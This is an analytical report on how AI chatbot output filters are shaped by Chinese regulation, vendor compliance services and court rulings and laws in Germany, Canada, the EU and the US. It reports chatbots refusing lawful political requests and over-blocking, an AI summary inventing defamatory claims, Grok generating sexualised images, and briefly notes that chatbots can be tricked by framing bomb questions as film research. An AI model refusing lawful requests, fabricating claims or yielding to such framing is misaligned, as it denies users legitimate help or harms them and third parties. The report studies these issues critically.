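To isolate the filter's effect, a tester would have to ask the app and a downloaded copy of the same model version the same questions. Comparing the V3 results on Azure with the NDSS results for DeepSeek's website doesn't isolate it, because the two teams used different questions.

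Under Chinese law, a company that offers a downloaded model to the public is itself a provider and needs its own checks. Baidu-Chat, for example, began hosting DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so users can reach the same models through either Baidu's filters or DeepSeek's. Someone who runs the model privately has no provider's filter, and a company abroad can choose its own filters.

### The services in late 2026

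All five services have changed since the NDSS study, and nobody appears to have repeated its measurements on current versions. Newer tests cover some of what it measured.

Services still withdraw answers. On 17 November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China for *The answers that disappear* (2026). Twice, text appeared and then vanished. In one exchange, the lab asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek found 29 search results and began to summarise reports of closed accounts. Two disappearances in a small test are too few to estimate a rate.

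*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 with English requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activities. The requests differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The models refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% about foreign countries and 28.5% about fictional places. Kimi, for instance, helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but not in Chinese ones. American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, but the gap was much smaller (22.9% against none).

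Liu and colleagues counted blocks by Qwen's platform as refusals, so the 86.1% figure reflects both the platform's filtering and the model's training. Doubao may use a crude check on topics. When the researchers asked it only to classify requests, it refused 62 of 432 times, and all 62 refusals were for requests about collective action in China. In Chinese, 23% of political answers were evasive without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English, so counting only refusals understates the restrictions in Chinese.

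Other tests from autumn 2026 found wide differences between models. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Between 17% and 41% of the answers were balanced, and the rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026) found that some models would criticise the government. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited evidence from the United Nations and others.

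Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified Qwen models, measured censorship in the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B in October and released a version without it. The company has an interest in the result, and anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication by 1 November.

Newer models may also give a filter less to block. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four generations of downloadable Qwen models that can interpret images, asking them in Chinese and English about sensitive photographs and people. From the oldest model to the newest, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Answers that promoted the official account, which might call a detention camp a vocational training centre, rose from 4.8% to 33.0%.

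A language model labelled the answers, and in a sample that human experts also checked, it missed more than half of those the experts considered slanted, so the true rates may be higher. The models also differed in size and design, so the trend may not reflect a deliberate change in training. But a filter for forbidden content would not normally stop an answer in official language. If a provider's models increasingly answer this way, its service will block less and appear more open in a count like the one from March 2025, even if users learn no more.

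## How enforcement changed what Chinese companies deploy

The CAC has the most power over a chat service before launch, because it can delay the launch until the model's answers satisfy it. After launch, officials can inspect the service, summon its operators, order changes, have app stores remove it and penalise the staff responsible. Companies have built and strengthened filters under this pressure, but the CAC is the only source of information on most of the changes they made in 2026.

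### From application to launch

For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models (trained it further on the start-up's own examples) and wanted to offer it to the public as a chat app. The writer asked vendors for help with filing.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers to describe the two procedures a company faces. Registering the algorithm is mostly a formality. Filing the model, which services for the public generally have to do, is much harder. The company submits its own security assessment, user agreement, labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. It also gives the provincial regulator accounts to question the model. Some of the lawyers said the CAC hired outside agencies to do this questioning. If the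 answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the testing starts again.

The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, and a company may not learn why it failed. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in July 2024 that a special CAC team had audited the company in its own conference room. The company failed the first time, couldn't tell why and asked its competitors for advice. It passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the interview.

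Companies that are unsure what officials want have reason to aim well above the published requirements. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of the 2,000 the standard requires, and to show a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. It gives this advice because provincial regulators often demand more than the standard does, according to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. In July 2024, the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported even larger numbers: 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. All these figures predate the current standard, and the differences suggest that demands varied between provinces or companies.

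The company also has to build its filter. Huan Li, who developed the chatbot Chatie.IO, told the *Financial Times* that developers add a layer to replace answers in real time because they find it very hard to control what a model writes. The layer sorts answers with classifiers like those in email spam filters, according to the article, which is reproduced in Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. Li said that answers in a sensitive category are replaced. This layer can't raise the model's score under the national standard, but it could help in the regulator's own tests if the test account gives access to the finished service.

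One vendor told ChinaTalk's writer that preparing the documents would take 15 working days and the CAC's review about four months. Reviews usually take two to five months, and a company that has to start again may wait a year. By then, a newer model may have made its product obsolete.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For a public chat service, Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better. The refusal rate is unknown because the government publishes only successful filings. There were 748 by the end of 2025, including 446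 from that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

### Pressure after launch

Officials stay in contact with a service after it launches, much as they do with social networks. In April 2026 they summoned the operators of three ByteDance products over missing or inadequate labels on AI content: the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the virtual-character app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local authorities issued warnings, ordered corrections and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". The CAC did not specify the penalties, but an employee who may be personally penalised for missing a violation has a strong reason to choose a strict filter setting. Regulators can also penalise staff over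 matters other than labels.

App stores also check compliance. In 2026 Huawei began checking generative AI filings and labels when it reviews new apps, according to the CAC's July 2026 statement on its AI campaign. A developer without a filing can therefore lose access to customers before a regulator has looked at any of its app's answers. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also recheck apps already in their stores.

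Few of the published cases are clear failures of a service's own output filter. The closest case involves a group of AI agents, mostly virtual characters on websites and apps, whose pictures, profiles and generated conversations contained pornography or other material harmful to minors. In its September 2026 statement, the CAC listed warnings, fines, removal and closure as the measures for operators that refused to make corrections.

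### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC runs campaigns against particular problems under the name Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). In April 2025 it launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and in April 2026 it launched a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications. The table compares the first phase of the 2025 campaign with both phases of the 2026 one.

| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
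|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Face-swapping, voice cloning, unauthorised apps, poor labelling | Missing filings, weak security review and filtering, data poisoning, poor labelling | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake accounts |
| Items removed | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | About 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
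| Products dealt with | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

In 2025 the CAC encouraged platforms to get better at detecting violations, according to CGTN's *China launches crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025). In 2026 it made inadequate review itself a target, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). A company could now be targeted for having a weak filter, even if inspectors had not yet found a serious violation that got through it. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that officials would also examine large models' safety review arrangements, registration and training data.

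The 14,000 products in the first phase of 2026 are websites, apps and agents that the authorities "dealt with" (处置). The term covers more than removal, so some of these products may still be available after corrections. The CAC also doesn't break down the figure by type of violation, so it's unclear how many products had poor filters and how many had operators who failed to file.

The items and accounts are even weaker evidence about chat services. Six of the seven types of case in the September statement concern people's accounts on platforms such as Douyin and Weibo that had posted, for example, AI-made videos of invented disasters or crude rewrites of *Journey to the West*. Removing such posts tests a social network's moderation and doesn't show how often Doubao or Qwen gives a prohibited answer.

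Larger removal totals don't prove that enforcement became more effective. The first phase of the 2026 campaign removed about six times as many items as the first phase of the 2025 campaign, but people were also producing more AI content, and the campaigns had different targets. The totals also don't show how many violations officials and platforms missed or how many acceptable posts they removed, so they can't be used to calculate recall or precision.

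The totals may also depend heavily on how one local office counts. By 12 June 2025, Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports the national totals, which the CAC announced eight days later. If those totals include Shanghai's figures, the city accounted for about 85% of the items and 77% of the products, even though ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek are all based elsewhere.

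### What companies changed

Almost all public information about how the companies responded in 2026 comes from the CAC's two statements. The CAC chose the examples and gave no error rates from before or after the changes.

In the July statement, the CAC credits Alibaba with improving its keyword interception and "digital fingerprint" matching so that it identifies violations more precisely. Fingerprint matching usually converts a known picture, video or text into a short code, then checks new material for the same or a similar code. It is an efficient way to catch copies of material that reviewers have already judged. A chat model mostly writes new sentences, so the method should help more with uploaded pictures and stock slogans than with the model's answers.

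Zhipu, another model developer, built a review model for several types of media that cross-checks conversations in which the user's intention reverses over several turns. The official test doesn't require such conversations. The CAC also reports that MiniMax blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and that DeepSeek looks for malicious samples in its training data. DeepSeek's check would not stop a bad answer from reaching a user.

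Some of the changes followed instructions from local regulators. The regulator in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba is based, had companies improve how well their software interprets meaning and run frequent regression tests. In a regression test, a company repeats old test questions after each change to check that earlier failures haven't come back. The questions need to include harmless ones, because otherwise software that blocks too much could still pass.

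In the second phase, Beijing's regulator told platforms to upgrade all their review strategies and get better at recognising new variants of prohibited content. The Chinese statement uses the verb "guide" (指导), while Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) uses "directed". Companies that need the same office's approval for their next model are unlikely to treat the guidance as optional.

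The September statement also says that Doubao, Qwen, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao strictly limited prohibited output, checked their training material and improved their labels. This is the most direct official claim about output filtering in chat services, but it doesn't specify whether the companies added keywords, lowered thresholds or retrained their models. Repeating the NDSS study's 240 queries now would be the first real test of the claim, because the study measured blocking in March 2025, before either campaign.

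### Buying help with the rules

ChinaTalk found sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, offering "AI evaluation testing" and quoting 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for help with the full generative AI filing. The seller writes the documents and deals with the regulator, while the customer remains responsible for improving the model. Some sellers promise a refund if the CAC rejects the application, and others promise to keep revising it. The *Wall Street Journal* compared such agencies to exam tutors, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*.

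Larger vendors sell review services. RealAI offers adversarial testing, content filtering and monitoring after launch. BotSmart tests for "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge other models' output. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have expanded their older security products to offer similar services.

A table in Alibaba Cloud's *What compliance requirements can AI security guardrails help you meet?* (2026) matches the company's guardrail service to specific rules and guidance. These include Article 6 of TC260-003 (on model security), two articles of the EU's AI Act, an American guide to attacks on machine learning, and texts from Hong Kong, Malaysia and Indonesia. As of March 2026 the page still cited TC260-003, a 2024 Chinese document, five months after the national standard had taken effect. It also doesn't explain, function by function, how the service satisfies each clause,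 so the table isn't proof of compliance.

For a large company, the vendors' fees are trivial. A five-person team pays the same fee out of a much smaller budget, and must also pay for the filter, the staff who monitor it and several months of salaries before it can launch to the public. Many local governments subsidise companies that complete the filing, sometimes with hundreds of thousands of yuan or more. But some of these programmes set a minimum model size, require local incorporation or make companies compete for the money, so a start-up can't count on getting a subsidy.

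A small developer can avoid much of this by calling a model that another company has already filed. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a vendor's guide, says that such an app will probably need only a simpler registration. Local regulators registered 330 of these apps and functions in 2025. This route makes it easier for small developers to enter the market, but they then depend on the companies that own the filed models.

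### Did regulation cause the filters?

The timing is consistent with the rules having led companies to add filters. China required providers to review what their services generated from January 2023, and the Interim Measures followed in August. By February 2024 Alibaba had published a white paper on content security that broadly followed the official requirements, and by that summer developers were describing their replacement layers to reporters. But Chinese companies also launched their first big public chatbots in 2023, so filters and rules would have appeared at about the same time even if companies had wanted the filters for their own reasons.

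Vendors are more explicit about the cause. BotSmart attributes the market's growth largely to the Interim Measures and their "mandatory review before launch". It has an interest in saying so, and its numbers are unreliable. Its white paper forecasts growth from 89 billion yuan in 2024 to 242 billion in 2028 at 22.3% a year, but those totals imply about 28%. Some sellers specialise in the CAC filing, which is better evidence because companies wouldn't pay for help with a filing that regulators didn't require.

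The strongest evidence comes from comparing versions of a product inside and outside China, and Apple is the clearest case. In the United States, Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, could use ChatGPT. For China, Apple planned for Alibaba to build an on-device layer that would filter and modify the output of Apple's models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025). AppleInsider described a requirement to turn the features off whenever an update was waiting, so that nobody could use an outdated filter. The national standard, which came out two months after the MacRumors report, requires a similar on-device check and regular keyword updates.

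The plan changed before launch. The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* describes a separate Chinese model, with Alibaba's Qwen built into the service and Baidu handling search. The CAC registered the service in July 2026. Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) noted that it was still unavailable in mainland China in October, almost two years after its launch elsewhere. A day later, China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported the approval. Apple had strong commercial reasons to launch sooner and sells similar phones everywhere, so Chinese rules are by far the best explanation for the local partners and most of the delay. It is not publicly known whether the final version contains the filter described in 2025.

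The evidence from Chinese models is similar but less clear. Woo (2025) reported in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers downloaded some of these models and ran them in the United States. That censorship must have come from software around the models. But *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. The NDSS team also encountered Chinese filters while connecting from the United States, so companies don't always switch them off for users abroad.

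Another possible explanation, besides enforcement, is that Chinese companies inherited their filtering practices from social media. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin turned from mainly human reviewers to automated detection as the number of internet users grew, with people judging the ambiguous cases. This explains why Chinese companies could filter chatbots so quickly and why they relied on keywords. The two explanations overlap, because those platforms had built much of their censorship to satisfy earlier regulation.

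The other is commercial risk. American companies also restrict violent and inappropriate output, partly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and Chinese companies would probably do the same even without content laws. But commercial risk doesn't explain why a service would withdraw a neutral sentence that names the country's president, unless the main risk to the business is the regulator.

Companies also had their own reasons to prefer filters to other controls. In April 2024, Alibaba argued that regulators should loosen their control of training data, except for a few red lines such as national security, and restrict the output instead. Filtering the output lets a developer train on more text and deal with any problems it causes later. The national standard allows less freedom than Alibaba wanted because it sets pass marks for both the data and the raw model.

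Regulation therefore explains why every large Chinese service blocks political content and prepares to do so before launch. It explains less well how much each service blocks, since Baidu-Chat and Doubao differed widely under the same rules.

### Protection and censorship

Supporters of the Chinese approach can point to the second phase of the 2026 campaign, which dealt with real harms: sexual chatbot conversations accessible to minors, disturbing cartoons aimed at children, and fake rescue footage that spread panic. Researchers outside China told Woo that Chinese chatbots are often safer on some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. Sheehan said that the Party's priority has always been political content, but that some people in the system care deeply about AI's other effects, especially on children.

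Sheehan added that Chinese chatbots can be easier to trick than American ones when the user writes in English, for instance by presenting a question about bombs as research for an action film. A service that is strict about politics in Chinese can still give dangerous instructions in another language.

Critics object to what the rules define as harm. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions that were marketed as a supplement to the standard and written with help from one of the main bodies drafting it. In these questions, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art counts as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. A filter built from these examples would block lawful criticism by design, however accurate it became.

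Reporters Without Borders makes a similar complaint in *Controlling information in the age of AI*. It asked DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba why their chatbots' answers resembled the government's account so closely. Only Alibaba replied, saying it was working to build its "governance capabilities".

Companies also over-block, filtering out questions that even the authorities would allow. The Hangzhou company had to guess why it had failed, and the safest response for a company in that position is to remove anything near the suspected cause. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, adds a technical reason. People who fear punishment avoid political subjects or write about them in code, so developers have fewer clear examples to train a detector on. Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute because people outside China discuss politics in different words. A detector trained on few good borderline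 examples will miss some coded criticism, and a cautious company may compensate by flagging more text, some of it harmless.

According to Woo, people familiar with the Chinese government's thinking said that it also doesn't want to regulate so heavily that China falls behind the United States in AI. The safety tests limit refusals, which restrains over-blocking by the model, and the CAC's head promised in August 2024 to simplify filing and reduce its cost. But neither of the CAC's 2026 statements gives the number of lawful answers that companies wrongly withheld, and companies that block too many face no comparable enforcement campaign.

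## Pressure from courts and regulators outside China

The big American providers built output filters before any law outside China specifically required them. Courts and legislatures have since added pressure. A German court has ordered Google to stop repeating false statements, the EU has banned image generators that lack adequate safeguards against certain sexual images, and American states have made rules for chatbots that users talk to about suicide. None of these measures sets a pass mark like China's, so a provider has to work out how good its filter must be and may not learn that it falls short until someone sues.

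### Filters that came before the laws

When Microsoft announced its Azure OpenAI Service in November 2021, it offered business customers tools to keep the model's output appropriate. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a checker that compared each picture with a list of sexual concepts and blacked out any that matched. In the same month, OpenAI's *New and Improved Content Moderation Tooling* announced free classifiers to detect hateful, violent and sexual text and text that promotes self-harm. OpenAI used them in ChatGPT from its launch on 30 November 2022, and warned in the launch announcement that they would miss some unsafe content and wrongly flag some safe content. China's deep synthesis rules took effect six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024.

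OpenAI's stated motive in 2022 was largely commercial. The classifiers would make its customers' products less likely to produce unsuitable text, so developers could use AI in sensitive settings such as schools. Meta similarly said it released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 to help developers who ran its models avoid risky output. Anthropic was instead following its own safety policy when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. It couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough for the policy to require them.

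These companies always faced some legal risk, since child abuse images were already illegal and anyone could sue for defamation. But no regulator had told them to install a filter. Commercial risk seems to be enough to make companies filter sex, violence and self-harm.

Filtering leaves gaps. OpenAI's 2022 classifiers, for example, did not check facts. Some providers also see permissiveness as a selling point. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual content.

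### Google's summary of a publisher

Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear with search results. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps, bills citing phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes.

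The model had mixed up the publisher with other companies. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), none of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary, the other plaintiff.

Their lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they complained again through its online form. A similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview later changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

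On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the injunction the publishers sought, and the ruling became widely known in June. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that two claims failed, one because the publishers had not disproved an alleged link with a debt collector and the other because the statement appeared in neither overview.

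German law has long protected search engines from this kind of claim. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a company that only lists other people's pages is an "indirect interferer", liable once someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. The court treated Google as a direct interferer, which is liable for its own statements, because the overview used its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The judges also noted that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims, so if Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody might be liable for the rest.

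LG München I also rejected Google's argument that checking is impractical. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, but the court held that Google could at least compare an overview with the pages it was based on. This is the same check as comparing an answer with supplied documents, and it suits this error well because the linked pages did not support the central claim.

The ruling does not clearly require Google to run that check on every overview before publishing it. The publishers had complained, so the court left open whether the duty begins only after a complaint. Complying with the injunction takes some care, because a keyword rule that blocked the publisher's name near "dubious" would also block the corrected overview.

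*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the same answer and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but the Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected a perfume distributor's trademark and competition claims over AI search answers about imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). That decision rests on different law, so it does not contradict the Munich ruling on defamation. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle more of these questions.

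### The same uncertainty with opposite results

The Hangzhou court treated the provider's limited control over its model as a reason to require proof of fault. In Munich, by contrast, uncertainty about future output was one reason the court granted an injunction against Google. Google argued that the offending text no longer appeared, so there was nothing left to forbid. The court replied that, given how the algorithms work, nobody could reliably rule out its return.

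Much of the difference comes from what the plaintiffs asked for. Liang sought damages, while the publishers sought an order to stop the statements. German courts can grant such an order without proof of fault, but they would normally require it for damages. The two courts' positions therefore differ less than the headlines about direct liability suggest.

The victims also differed in that Liang had used the app and could read its warnings, while the publishers were third parties. A warning to users does little for a company whose customers read that it runs a scam. In any case, the Munich judges found no sign in the overview that it might be unreliable. They added that people are not usually excused for a statement because others can check it, and that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to open every link.

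A third difference is that an AI Overview comes with its sources attached, which makes its answers much easier to check. The Hangzhou case involved an app that takes questions on any subject, and the court thought it infeasible to check every answer.

### An airline's promise

A Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence law to Air Canada after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. In November 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, Air Canada did not give the discount after travel.

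In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

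The airline said it would comply. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot predates ChatGPT and may not have been generative, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on that. A company that uses a chatbot to state its own terms can check the answers against those terms. A few hundred dollars per mistake can add up if the chatbot gives every customer the same wrong answer.

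### The Grok images and the EU ban

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, made from ordinary photographs posted online. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to ban nudifier apps after worldwide outrage over the images.

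The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits a provider from offering a system in two situations:

- The system is intended to produce such material.
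- Its design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

The first rule bans nudification apps as products, and the second covers general image services such as Grok. A person or company using a system breaks the ban only if their purpose is to make the forbidden material, not if the system produces it by accident.

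The law does not require an output filter. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official publication of the same law, list content classification and filtering among the measures a provider could use, along with data cleaning, refusal training, prompt checks and abuse detection. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The provider must account for people trying to bypass them.

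This is a duty of means, but it is demanding and becomes stricter as filters improve. The text does not specify how many images can get through before prevention stops counting as reliable. The Commission has published draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### What an image filter would have to judge

A service can't identify banned images with a nudity classifier alone. It must also determine whether the image is realistic, whether it shows a real, identifiable person, and whether that person consented, and it can't determine consent from the image itself. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish bodies or nudes that depict nobody in particular.

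A photo-editing provider can compare the picture before and after an edit. The ban does not cover changes such as a new background or better contrast, as long as they don't expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown. A cautious service could therefore block every edit that exposes more of a person in an uploaded photograph. It would then also refuse adults who wanted such an edit of their own picture, and the ban does not penalize that refusal.

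A filter for child abuse material doesn't have to assess consent, but it has to estimate apparent age, and testing it is legally sensitive. The recitals allow red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) where national law provides a defence. Whether a provider can measure its filter's recall, the share of such material it catches, may therefore depend on the country where it runs the test.

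Downloadable models are harder still, because a user can remove a separate filter and it is unclear when doing so becomes a "significant technical modification". The recitals say corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mention open-source releases.

### Enforcing the ban

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading.

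NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU. Better filters wouldn't help there, because the sites exist to make nudified images.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of only eight were online at the time, while many of the others appeared on pages that linked their names to nudification tools or in leftover search results. Shultz and colleagues note that American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, whereas EU law has no fixed deadline. They prefer prevention because removal starts after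 the harm and depends on victims finding the images.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the Digital Services Act, its existing law on online platforms. The Commission is investigating the Grok affair under that act. The act deals mainly with how a platform manages risks and spreads content, while the new ban applies to an image generator even if it has no social network attached.

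### Talk of suicide

New York and California, like China, have rules for companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also covers what the chatbot writes. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol has to include a crisis referral when a user raises the subject. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator can hardly comply with either law without software that recognises when a conversation turns to suicide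 or self-harm, though neither law mentions a filter. China's companion rules go further by requiring the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is at risk.

From July 2027, operators in California must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The number will be hard to interpret. A count of 50,000 could mean that many users were in danger or that a service's classifier wrongly flagged song lyrics, and it would not include users in danger whom the classifier missed.

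State attorneys general have also sued over ChatGPT, a general-purpose service. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. Their examples include conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for different age groups and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

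The states still have to prove these allegations. If they succeed on the claim about safety, what a provider tells the public about its filter will matter as well as how well the filter works. A company that published its filter's miss rate would be harder to accuse of misleading people, but it would also give plaintiffs a number to use against it.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Content covered | Is a filter named? | Test applied | Who pays for a miss | Penalty for wrongful blocking |
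|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules and national standard | Political, criminal and personal harms; accuracy | Review of output required, by technical or human means | Strict for illegal content; effective measures for accuracy | Provider, through correction orders, suspension or damages | None for the filter; the standard limits refusals by the model |
| Munich injunction | Unlawful statements about a company | No; the statements must stop | Whether the statement is the provider's own; no fault needed | Google, up to €250,000 per repeat | None |
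| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Wrong information given to a customer | No | Reasonable care | The company using the chatbot | None |
| EU ban | Sexual images without consent; child abuse material | Yes, as one option | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | Provider, or a user who makes the material on purpose | None |
| California's companion law | Suicide and self-harm | No; a protocol is required | Whether the operator has and follows the protocol | Operator | None |
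| State suits against OpenAI | Harmful conversations; claims about safety | No | Not yet decided | OpenAI, if the states win | None |

China's rules cover by far the most content, and the EU ban comes closest to them in describing the systems for filtering and reviewing output. The courts mostly let providers decide how to deal with false statements.

The last column is nearly empty. All these regimes can make it expensive for a provider to miss output it should have blocked, but a provider that blocks too much loses only annoyed customers. A company that responds only to legal penalties would therefore lower its threshold for blocking until users began to leave.

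### The free-speech objection

That imbalance is the basis of an old argument against strict liability for speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller would then sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. A chat service that is liable for every unlawful output it fails to block has the same incentive to withhold lawful material, and it can do so far faster than a bookseller can read.

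The Munich court's answer is that Google was the author, not the bookseller. Google wrote the false statement and could have checked it against the sources, and the victim had nobody else to sue. I find this argument hard to dispute when the AI invents a fact about a real company. It is less convincing when a summary accurately reports a disputed accusation, which a provider worried about liability might also delete.

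The Munich court also gave opinions written by a model less weight than opinions written by a person. According to PPC Land, it reasoned that a model's opinion expresses nobody's conviction and that offering AI search is primarily a commercial activity. But readers have an interest in receiving information whatever produced it, and courts can overlook that interest when they give speech less weight because of its source.

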